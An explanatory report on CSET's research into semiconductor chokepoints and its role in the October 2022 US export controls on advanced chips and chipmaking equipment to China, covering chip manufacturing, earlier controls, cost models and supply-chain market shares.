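# CSET's research on semiconductor chokepoints and the October 2022 US chip export controls

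## How advanced chips are made and how the United States controlled them before 2021

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces American export controls, issued the rule. For three years before that, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had argued that the United States and its allies could limit China's access to advanced computing by controlling a few inputs to chipmaking that China could not replace. By 2021 several of them had joined the Biden administration. The Wire China reported in 2025 that they helped turn the idea into policy there. People disagree about how much CSET influenced the rule. Judging its influence requires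 knowing how advanced chips are made and how the United States was already restricting China's access to them before any CSET researcher took office.

CSET opened in early 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the US intelligence community's research agency, and was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created the year before. In *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Georgetown University announced a founding grant of $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy remained the main funder, and CSET says a later agreement with it brought the center's total funds for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the first grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security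 and Emerging Technology* (2019). It wanted policymakers to have better advice. It complained that national security officials think too much about technological superiority, and warned that a single-minded pursuit of it could make accidents and arms races in artificial intelligence (AI) much more dangerous.

### From design to finished chip

A chip is a group of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The circuits consist mainly of transistors, which are microscopic switches. Nvidia's A100, one of the first two chips that the Biden administration restricted in 2022, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the area of a large postage stamp. The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs very many calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same parallel arithmetic also suits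 training AI models. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

Nvidia designs the A100 but has another company manufacture it. The industry calls such firms "fabless" (a fab is a chip factory). Nvidia's engineers start from requirements for performance and cost, turn these into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the model into a physical layout. They simulate the circuit and check for errors before sending the design to the fab. For a leading AI chip, this work takes a year or longer. The designer also has to choose a manufacturing process at the start, because the fab supplies the data on what its process can print, and a layout for one process can't be used for another without changes.

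The A100's layout goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Fabs cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and few companies have kept up. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), TSMC had 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024. The American share of all chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021.

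A fab starts with wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across, and photomasks, which act as stencils, each carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of material. The fab then coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the wafer, and developing the photoresist opens gaps in it that follow the pattern. An etching tool removes the film beneath the gaps. The fab washes off the remaining photoresist, leaving the pattern in the film, and repeats the cycle for the next layer. Between cycles, ion implanters add substances that alter the silicon's electrical behaviour, and polishing tools flatten the surface. Once the transistors are finished, the fab adds layers of metal to wire them together, using much the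 same process. Chipmaking takes hundreds of steps, and process control tools inspect the wafer along the way because a defect missed early wastes all the work that follows.

Each of these machines comes from a handful of specialist companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and ASML, the leader in lithography, is Dutch. CSET's January 2021 reports quantified how concentrated each of these markets was. A fab needs every type of tool, so even an excellent lithography machine is of little use without etching equipment.

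Manufacturers sort their processes into generations called nodes, which they label in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. TSMC makes the A100 at its 7 nm node. The number used to be the width of a chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nm on a 130 nm chip. More than a decade ago it became hard to keep shrinking features, so engineers packed circuits more densely by other means, such as building transistors upwards, while marketing departments kept lowering the number. A 7 nm chip therefore need not have any feature that measures 7 nm. A lower number still indicates a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, but engineers can no longer tell from it how a chip will perform, and regulators cannot check it by measuring the chip.

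Progress from node to node has depended heavily on lithography. In the CSET brief *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, Khan (2020) describes which machines can serve which nodes. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, can serve the nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. At 5 nm a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength and which only ASML has brought to market. To produce that light, ASML's machine fires droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second and hits each one twice with a laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including lenses, so the optics consist of mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers, which ASML developed with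 the German firm ZEISS (ASML, *Our business strategy*).

The A100's processor is a logic chip, which performs computations. It also needs memory chips to hold the data it works on, and the manufacturing processes for the two are so different that no fab can make both on one piece of silicon. AI chips use a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the manufacturer stacks several memory chips and runs wires vertically through them. The A100 has 40 gigabytes of it. The parts are joined in a step called packaging. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, tests them, and encases the good ones. For an AI chip, it also places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a base with very fine wiring that lets data pass between them quickly. This kind of packaging has become a separate source of progress because the processor can hardly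 get any larger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, lithography machines at the time could print a chip of at most about 850 square millimetres, and the A100 is within 3 percent of that limit.

### How an export control works

The Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains, sets out "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical data with both civilian and military uses, and the countries for which each item requires a licence. A company that wants to ship a listed item to China applies to BIS, and officials from Commerce, Defense and State may all take part in the decision. Calling an item "controlled" means only that the exporter has to apply for a licence, which officials may grant or refuse. They decided applications for ordinary Chinese buyers case by case and approved most of them. Under a presumption of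 denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. An American employer also needs a licence to give a Chinese engineer in California access to controlled technical data, because the rules treat this as a "deemed export".

In October 2020 the list had large gaps. According to Khan, it covered EUV machines, some deposition tools and some ion implanters, but left out etching and process control tools, EDA software and GPUs. It was unclear whether the list covered AI chips customised for a single kind of workload, such as those Google designs for itself. Any Chinese company that the US government had not singled out could buy an A100 GPU without official review.

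One of the gaps was a matter of arithmetic. The list controlled lithography machines able to print a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less, a threshold that seems at first to catch ArF immersion. But a technical note defined that feature by a formula:

minimum resolvable feature = 0.35 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and in the best ArF immersion machines it reaches 1.35. These machines use 193 nm light, so the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. This calculated value put the machines about 5 nm outside the controls, although fabs could use them to make chips down to the 7 nm node.

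The Entity List is a separate instrument that names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS can extend the requirement to everything under its jurisdiction, including goods that other Chinese companies can buy without one. About 180 Chinese organisations were on the list in autumn 2020. A listing quickly cuts off supply from the United States, but it does not guarantee the intended result. Khan concludes that BIS's 2015 listing of several of China's national supercomputing centres backfired. The centres could no longer obtain Intel's Xeon processors, so Chinese engineers turned to a domestic design and used it to build Sunway TaihuLight, the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018.

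Most chips never pass through the United States. Two rules determine whether US controls still apply to them. Under the first, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under US controls when American controlled content makes up more than a set share of its value. For most chips going to China that share was 25 percent, though for logic chips on the control list it was zero. American designs did not count towards the share once they were part of a physical product. AMD, an American chip designer, could therefore send a controlled processor design to Taiwan for manufacture, and the finished chips could go on to China outside US control, no matter how much of their value came from the design.

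The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make using certain American technology, software or equipment, regardless of what the goods contain. Before 2020, it applied only where that technology was itself highly controlled, so it did not cover most foreign chip production.

Beyond these rules, the United States depended on other governments, and the system for coordinating with them was weak. During the Cold War, Washington and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep common lists of technology to deny to the Soviet bloc. They disbanded it in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the present controls, describes Wassenaar as far looser. Wassenaar's 42 members agree on a list of sensitive items and exchange information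 about sales, but each decides for itself what to license. The arrangement names no target countries, and Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the list. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status, though it bases its own controls on the list.

A member of the arrangement can make a sale that another member has refused. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an inquiry by the auditors of the US Congress, describes one such case. In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a deposition machine to a semiconductor institute in Hebei because it feared the machine would be put to military use. A German competitor, Aixtron, sold the institute an equivalent one. Emcore lost a sale worth millions of dollars, and the US government lodged a diplomatic protest.

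### Two generations behind

For years these controls were meant to keep China some distance behind, and officials accepted that it would go on advancing. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the practice was to hold Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. This practice was not written into any regulation. When GAO included it in a draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that it was American policy. But the Commerce Department's own detailed comments described certain sales to China as "limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels".

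The practice was failing. GAO calculated that the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, and that China's best fabs were only about one generation behind. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, the government reviewed applications for licences to export nearly $1.6 billion worth of chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and refused about 0.5 percent by value. European and Japanese companies were selling China similar machines, and no other Wassenaar member regarded the trade as a danger. In 2008, GAO found that Chinese manufacturers were still advancing but remained one generation behind.

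The controls loosened further in the following decade. In 2016 BIS removed from the control list an important class of etching equipment that American firms actually sold. By 2018 so few of American firms' machines needed a licence that the government received only seven applications that year to export chipmaking equipment to China, and it approved them all.

### The first Trump administration and its targets

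US export control policy began to change in 2018, one company at a time. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act that year, giving the president broad and permanent authority to impose export controls, but the year's most consequential case grew out of an old sanctions investigation.

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. American investigators caught it selling Iran equipment that contained US chips, and in March 2017 it pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine. Early in 2018 they found that it was breaking the terms of the settlement and had made false statements about it. In April the US government barred ZTE from buying American chips. International telecommunications standards specified many of these parts, so ZTE had no substitute, and production stopped. ZTE had been profitable and growing, but within months it was close to bankruptcy. President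 Trump then rescued it at the personal request of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that this was the moment when Beijing began to treat chips as a national security issue. Outsiders cannot see how China's leaders reach decisions, but the circumstantial evidence is good. In July 2018 the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies for which the country depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. The Chinese phrase for these technologies translates as "chokepoints" or "strangleholds". Chinese companies began to stockpile chips and equipment, and in 2019 the state added $35 billion to its main semiconductor investment fund. If CSIS is right, much of the harm from such controls, in the form of a China determined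 to do without American technology, had been done before the Biden administration took office.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, fared worse than ZTE. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2018, with a presumption that export licenses would be denied, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American memory company Micron. Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing the machines. Engineers from Applied Materials "packed up and left" on the day of the announcement, according to an account Khan quotes, and those from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Executives at Japanese equipment firms said they would also avoid companies on the list, partly because they feared angering the United States by taking business from American rivals. Jinhua halted operations in 2019. No treaty obliged the Dutch or the Japanese to go along. Khan suggests that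 ASML may have left because it saw that its machines had little value in a fab without American deposition, etching and process control tools.

The same instrument had much less effect on Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company. BIS listed it in 2019, again with a presumption of denial. Synopsys, a leading American EDA firm, stopped sending software updates, which kept Huawei's design subsidiary HiSilicon from developing the most advanced chips. But HiSilicon's designs met only about a fifth of Huawei's demand, and Huawei had been stockpiling American components for a year. Most importantly, the listing did not change the de minimis rule or the FDPR, so American chip companies could keep supplying Huawei from factories abroad, and TSMC could keep manufacturing for it in Taiwan. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience for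 the Trump administration" because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports.

The two cases differed in what each company had to buy. Jinhua was trying to equip a fab and could not do it without American machines and the engineers who installed them. Huawei mostly needed finished chips, which were plentiful outside the United States.

BIS closed this route in May 2020 by rewriting the FDPR for Huawei alone. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains, any firm anywhere that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei now came under US export controls. Advanced fabs everywhere use American tools, so the change reached TSMC. It also let the United States use its position in chipmaking equipment to control chips that no American company had made. In October 2020, Khan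 wrote that Huawei might run out of chips. Huawei found some relief in November by selling its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly transferring research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. Huawei later recovered, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites it as an example of a determined target adapting.

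The United States first acted against Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, through an ally. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. ASML said that it had obtained the necessary export licence, but it had a backlog of orders, and the licence expired before the machine shipped. Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew it. This kept SMIC from the equipment it would need to reach 5 nm, although ArF immersion machines remained on sale. The restriction depended entirely on the Dutch government's willingness to do what the United States asked.

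The administration then restricted sales by SMIC's American suppliers. In 2020 BIS widened its controls on exports for military use in China to cover many more kinds of chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial. In September it told US equipment firms that they needed licences to sell to SMIC, saying that SMIC sold chips to the Chinese military. Before leaving office the administration also put SMIC on the Entity List. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, later described his own administration's controls as a continuation of this policy.

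All these measures applied to named companies or to military use, and the rest of the Chinese market stayed open. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

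## CSET's first arguments for controlling chipmaking equipment, 2019–2020

CSET argued for equipment controls before it published any papers on chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, and in November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on a list that included AI. In his response of January 10, 2019, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Jason Matheny advised BIS to control the equipment that makes AI chips, but not AI software or, for the time being, the chips themselves.

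Over the next fifteen months, three CSET researchers, Saif Khan, Carrick Flynn and Alexander Mann, developed this short letter into a full argument. They argued that progress in AI depends on computing power, and that computing power on the necessary scale is affordable only with the newest chips. Fabs could make those chips only with equipment that China could not produce, so they concluded that the United States and its allies should restrict that equipment.

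### Why hardware

CSET describes machine learning as depending on an "AI triad" of computing power, algorithms and data, a framework that its researcher Ben Buchanan set out in 2020. Export controls could in principle target any of the three. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) considered the options and rejected most of them.

Flynn compared general-purpose AI software, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, to a machinist's shop in which engineers make specialised tools. Companies give this software away because outside developers improve it for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. Flynn argued that because the software is already on the internet, a control would come too late to keep it from China and would mostly hamper the Americans who work on it. He thought the deemed-export rule would add to the harm,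 since more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers are immigrants. Matheny had also objected that nobody could write a clear definition of the principles, model weights and datasets to be controlled, so careful researchers would share too little while unscrupulous ones exploited the ambiguity. Flynn made an exception for software and data with a specific military or surveillance use, but thought that existing rules already covered them.

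That left hardware, and in *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) gave figures for how much of it AI needed. The computation used to train leading systems had doubled every few months since 2012. Training one of Google DeepMind's best systems cost between $5 million and $100 million, and computation made up nearly 30 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Later evidence supports this part of the argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2026 that computing hardware was the largest single expense in AI development.

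### What an older chip costs

China could already make older chips in 2020, and a laboratory with enough of them can in theory do the same calculations as one with new chips. The case for controls therefore depended on showing that old chips cost too much to use. Khan and Mann tried to show this in CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020.

CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* modelled a hypothetical GPU with the same area as Nvidia's P100, 610 square millimetres, but made at TSMC's 5 nm node. It would have 90.7 billion transistors, compared with 15.3 billion in the P100, which is made at 16 nm. The paper then estimated what TSMC would charge for the same number of transistors at older nodes. Tom's Hardware reproduced the results for the most recent nodes in *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per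 wafer in the model.

| Node | Price of a wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16 nm wafer but holds about six times as many transistors, so the price per chip is 28 percent lower at 5 nm. From 7 nm to 5 nm, the price per chip rises slightly. Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) gives the model's estimates of the designer's other costs per 5 nm chip as $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, which bring the total to $426. The 16 nm "chip" in the table would cover some 3,600 square millimetres, over four times the area a lithography machine can print at once, so it could not be made as one piece of silicon. The buyer would need about six P100-sized chips instead.

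CSET concluded from this work that chips at 16 nm and below are at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over a three-year life, a much larger advantage than a 28 percent saving. Most of the difference comes from factors the table omits. Older chips have larger transistors, which are slower and use more power, so their electricity costs soon become disproportionately high. The full comparison also includes chips as old as 90 nm, the level Khan expected China to end up at without imported machines.

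Khan then added that chips designed for AI are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as general-purpose processors. Multiplied by the tenfold advantage of newer manufacturing, this gave an advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. Equipment controls affect only the manufacturing part, because a Chinese company without access to new machines could still design a chip for AI and have it made on an old process. The penalty they impose is therefore a factor of ten or more, which would turn a $100 million training run into a $1 billion one and make it much slower. Khan and Mann thought this made work at the frontier virtually impossible. It would shut out most companies, though perhaps not a government planning to spend $150 billion on its chip industry.

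Jones (2020), whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, also criticized the model in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. He objected that CSET had used TSMC's average ratio of depreciation to other costs for every node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, so a 90 nm line has no depreciation left, while a 5 nm line has a great deal. CSET also used a depreciation rate of about 25 percent a year, when even a new line loses less than 20 percent. Jones concluded that the wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, although not by an order of magnitude. If he is right, correcting the errors would strengthen CSET's argument, because new chips would look cheaper and old ones more expensive.

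Later chips support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. Better design accounts for part of that gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of manufacturing, but a country limited to 2016 chips would have fallen very far behind.

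### Machines that China could not make

CSET's first paper on where to apply pressure was Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). It drew on an idea from political science that Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence," in which a state with authority over the hubs of a global network can cut its adversaries off from it. Khan identified lithography as such a hub in chipmaking. Only ASML sold EUV machines, and only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold ArF immersion machines. He ranked deposition, etching and process control tools as secondary chokepoints. These tools were also his fallback if the Netherlands refused to take part, because the United States and Japan dominated the markets for them and could restrict them together.

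Khan estimated that without imported machines, China's fabs would eventually be able to make 90 nm chips at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or better. The Chinese company SMEE was developing a 90 nm lithography machine, but he found little evidence that it was reliable or commercially viable.

Khan and the experts he consulted thought that China's main difficulty in catching up in chipmaking equipment was a lack of know-how that engineers learn only on the job, rather than a lack of money or blueprints. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which CSET published with the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn (2020) explained why it would be hard for China to hire engineers with this know-how. China had staffed its fabs partly by recruiting perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan. But Taiwan has no significant equipment industry to recruit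 from, and the proposed controls would make it illegal for American, Japanese and Dutch engineers to take their expertise to China.

They also pointed out that China was making little effort to develop its own chipmaking equipment. It produced about 2 percent of the world's supply, and one state fund had put 65 percent of the $12.7 billion it had spent by 2017 into fabs and only 8 percent into equipment and materials. But this is weak evidence about what China would do under an embargo, because a government has little reason to fund the development of machines that its fabs can import.

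In December 2019, Khan wrote that his preliminary analysis suggested China would remain dependent for at least another decade. He added that a thorough assessment needed more research and that nobody knew how long a concerted Chinese effort would take. Four months later, in *Why AI Chips Matter*, he wrote that concerted allied action could hold China back for "at least a decade, if not longer", and he no longer called the estimate preliminary.

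### What Khan and Flynn proposed

In the Brookings paper, Khan and Flynn turned the analysis into a policy, starting from the economics of fabs. Each new node cost more than the last and needed a larger scale to be profitable, so companies kept dropping out. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or were planning the capacity to make chips at 180 nm or below, a level the industry had first reached twenty years earlier. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had or were planning capacity at 5 nm. If the world can support only a handful of advanced fabs, each one China builds with state money displaces one somewhere else. Between 2014 and 2018, SMIC received subsidies worth more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with roughly 1 to 3 percent for the three leaders.

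Even so, China was well behind. Chinese firms had 15.2 percent of the world's fab capacity measured in wafers, but only 3 percent measured in transistors. Khan and Flynn preferred the transistor measure, which gives more weight to advanced production. SMIC had just begun to make small numbers of 14 nm chips, about five years after the leaders. Khan and Flynn thought SMIC might still catch up because progress at the frontier was slowing, but only if foreign companies kept selling it chipmaking equipment.

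Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse licences for lithography machines that could be used at the 45 nm node or below. The three countries already controlled some of this equipment but usually granted the licences. Khan and Flynn also asked them to close a gap in the control formula that left the best ArF immersion machines uncontrolled, and to adopt a presumption of denial for other equipment that only the three countries and their allies could supply.

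Khan had explained in 2019 why he thought the threshold could be set at 45 nm or 65 nm, but not as high as 90 nm. Restricting 90 nm machines would give SMEE a captive market and bring little security, because AI chips made at 90 nm are so slow.

Equipment makers also repair the machines they sell, and Khan and Flynn assumed that Chinese companies could not keep them running alone. Under the controls, the machines already in China's fabs would wear out and the lines at 45 nm and below would close. China's share of world capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent measured in wafers, and from 3 to 0.2 percent measured in transistors. The precision of these figures is a little misleading. Khan and Flynn calculated them by removing all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below and assuming that China would not replace any of it. The figures are estimates of China's loss if the policy worked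 completely, and are not evidence that it would work. The underlying data were also rough, because they counted planned capacity as if it existed and treated every fab as making only its most advanced chips.

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and other foreign companies also had fabs in China, which further complicated the controls. Khan and Flynn called the choice of how to treat these fabs difficult. As a compromise, they suggested letting the fabs buy equipment for their existing lines but not for upgrades or new construction.

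The Brookings paper's most optimistic claim was that equipment companies would lose little or no revenue in the long run. The world would need the same number of chips wherever fabs made them, so orders lost in China would reappear in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. The paper cited ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who had said that a machine denied to one country would go to another. But Wennink was talking about EUV machines, which ASML could not build fast enough to meet demand. His confidence is a poor guide to the prospects of Applied Materials or Nikon, which earned 30 and 28 percent of their revenue in China. Khan had been more cautious in December, when he warned of short-term losses, Chinese retaliation, and companies moving abroad to escape the controls, as had happened with American satellite technology. The Brookings paper addressed lost revenue and suggested joint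 research funding to reduce the losses, but it did not discuss retaliation.

All of this depended on allies. In another CSET report, published in February 2020, Andrew Imbrie, Tarun Chhabra and three colleagues argued more broadly that the United States had to work with allies and partners to shape the course of AI. Chhabra was among the CSET researchers who later joined the Biden administration.

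### Machines first, chips later

CSET researchers who wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips opposed a ban on selling them because of the precedent of Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that Chinese engineers built with domestic processors after the United States cut off the supply of Intel's. Matheny estimated that the export control had cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars and that the Chinese chip industry had gained as much, along with valuable experience.

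Flynn concluded from this that the United States should control chipmaking machines before it restricted chips. China was importing more than $300 billion worth of chips a year. If the United States stopped selling, much of that money would go to Chinese fabs, which could use it to expand as long as they could buy foreign machines. If the machines were already controlled, Chinese buyers would have no domestic supplier, and a restriction on chips would work. Flynn suspected that American machines had helped China get around an American chip control when it built TaihuLight. One source named SMIC as the maker of the computer's processors, and SMIC had imported much of its equipment from the United States under a programme that spared it the normal licence review, though Flynn admitted that the maker's identity was unclear.

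Controls on equipment are also easier to enforce. ASML made a few dozen EUV machines a year and sold them for nearly $120 million each. The machines are too big and delicate to smuggle, and an owner would notice if one were stolen.

China would still be able to buy chips, except for its military and surveillance apparatus. Khan defended this in April 2020 on a Brookings podcast, *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions*. He said that chips had greatly improved the living standards of ordinary Chinese people and that the aim was not to reverse that. American chip designers such as Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm earned between a quarter and two-thirds of their revenue in China and spent part of it on research, so Chinese consumers were in effect subsidising the democracies' chip industry.

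His host, Lindsey Ford, pointed out that it is often very hard to tell what a buyer in China will do with a chip, and that the same surveillance technology can serve civilian and repressive purposes. Khan agreed that there was "no precise solution" to this problem. He suggested watching especially closely state bodies, companies close to the government, and anyone building supercomputers or large data centres with likely military uses. He said private companies that worked with the military should go on the Entity List and lose access to all chips, and he hoped that the risk of discovery would deter the rest. The scheme would have required officials to find out what thousands of Chinese customers were doing with chips after delivery, whereas the equipment controls required them only to keep track of a few large machines.

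### What the controls were meant to prevent

These texts discuss military competition and misuse by an authoritarian government together, because the same chips serve both. Khan and Flynn listed hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons design, codebreaking, autonomous drones and surveillance tools as uses for these chips. Flynn closed his brief with the words "global stability and human rights". Matheny wrote of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI.

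None of them thought this had happened yet. Flynn wrote that "AI leadership is America's to lose" and worried that clumsy controls on software would help America lose it.

CSET's arguments closest to AI safety are about arms races. Khan said on the podcast that Chinese reliance on imported chips could pre-empt arms races and the spread of many dangerous technologies. His reasoning seems to be that a country cannot race against rivals it depends on for computing power. This would require Beijing to accept a dependence it had been working to end since the ZTE affair. The case for equipment controls does not include accidents, the other danger Open Philanthropy had raised when it funded CSET.

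## The January 2021 reports on chokepoints

In January 2021, the month Joe Biden became president, CSET published two reports containing the thorough assessment of China's dependence that Khan had said in 2019 was still needed. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson 2021) went through the industry product by product and recorded which countries' firms could make each one. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) used the results to list possible export controls, with advice on which to try first and what to do if an ally refused to join.

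### Who makes what

Semiconductor sales totaled $444.5 billion in 2019. Khan and colleagues divided this sum among design ($143.0 billion), fabrication ($248.1 billion), and assembly, testing and packaging ($53.4 billion). To calculate the share of the industry's total value that each segment adds, they subtracted what companies at each stage spend on software, machines and wafers, and counted those inputs as separate segments. They then estimated the market share of each country's firms in each segment. The figures below are percentages.

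| Segment | Share of value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5 | 96 | <1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | <1 |
| Core IP | 0.9 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 43 | 2 |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 0 | 10 | 56 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Fab equipment | 14.9 | 44 | 2 | 29 | <1 | 23 | 1 |
| Assembly and test equipment | 2.4 | 23 | 9 | 44 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Design | 29.8 | 47 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
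| Fabrication | 38.4 | 33 | 22 | 10 | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 29 | 5 | 14 |
| Whole supply chain | 100 | 39 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 6 |

Core IP means ready-made blocks of circuit design that chip designers license, often from the British company Arm. The bottom row weights each country's market shares by the value of the segments. China's 7 percent of fabrication contributes 2.7 percentage points (0.384 × 7), its 5 percent of design contributes 1.5 points, and its 14 percent of assembly, testing and packaging contributes 1.3 points. Everything else adds about half a point, for a total of 6 percent. American firms had 39 percent and firms from allied countries had 53 percent.

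The totals are rough estimates. Fabless companies pay a foundry (a fab that makes chips for other firms), so their fabrication costs are visible. Intel and Samsung make their own chips, so there is no such payment to measure. Khan and colleagues assumed that fabrication takes the same share of sales at such companies as at fabless ones, about 56 percent, and counted the rest as design. A different assumption would shift the balance between design and fabrication, but it would not change the figures for equipment and software, which the case for controls rests on.

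Counting firms by headquarters matters more. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) reported that American companies made 47 percent of the world's chip sales in 2019, while the United States had only 11 percent of fabrication. China looks weaker by headquarters than by location, since about 20 percent of the world's fab capacity was in China in 2020 and foreign companies owned more than 40 percent of that. Headquarters is a sensible measure for export controls, because a government can usually give orders to companies based in its territory, but it is a poor guide to how a war over Taiwan would affect chip supplies.

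A segment's value also does not show how much depends on it. No company can mass-produce 5 nm chips without EDA software and ASML's EUV machines, yet EDA software adds 1.5 percent of the value and the EUV machines brought in $3.1 billion in 2019. Khan and colleagues therefore also rated American and Chinese abilities in dozens of individual products. They called a product a chokepoint if advanced chipmaking required it and only the United States and its allies could supply it. They based these ratings on their own judgement of market data and company reports. In the companion brief, Khan added that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is expensive, physically hard to steal or copy, dependent on know-how that engineers learn on the job, and made by few suppliers. An EUV machine, with 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing, meets all of these conditions. EDA software is easy to pirate,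 which counted against it when he ranked the controls.

China did best in packaging and raw materials and worst in lithography. SMEE now said it had its 90 nm lithography machine, but not even Chinese fabs were using it for mass production. Chinese state media had reported a machine that reached 22 nm with 365 nm light, but Khan and colleagues dismissed this as inconsistent with what was known about the technology. SMIC's 14 nm lines could process 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips at 16 nm and below. Chinese wafer makers had built or planned enough capacity to supply about 12 percent of the 300 mm wafers that Chinese-owned fabs needed.

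China was also closing other gaps. The Chinese company Piotech sold deposition tools that were supposedly good enough for some 5 nm work, and the three researchers were unsure how long deposition would remain a chokepoint. The United States also had gaps, mainly in lithography machines, wafers and leading-edge foundries. Its allies filled all of them, so if the United States imposed an embargo without its allies, China could still buy from other countries.

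### Slowing China's fabs

Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips, so that the democracies selling them could influence how China used them. He also wanted advanced fabs to stay in friendly countries. He ranked three goals for export controls: to slow China's construction of fabs, to slow its progress in chip design if that failed, and then to control which Chinese buyers could obtain advanced chips.

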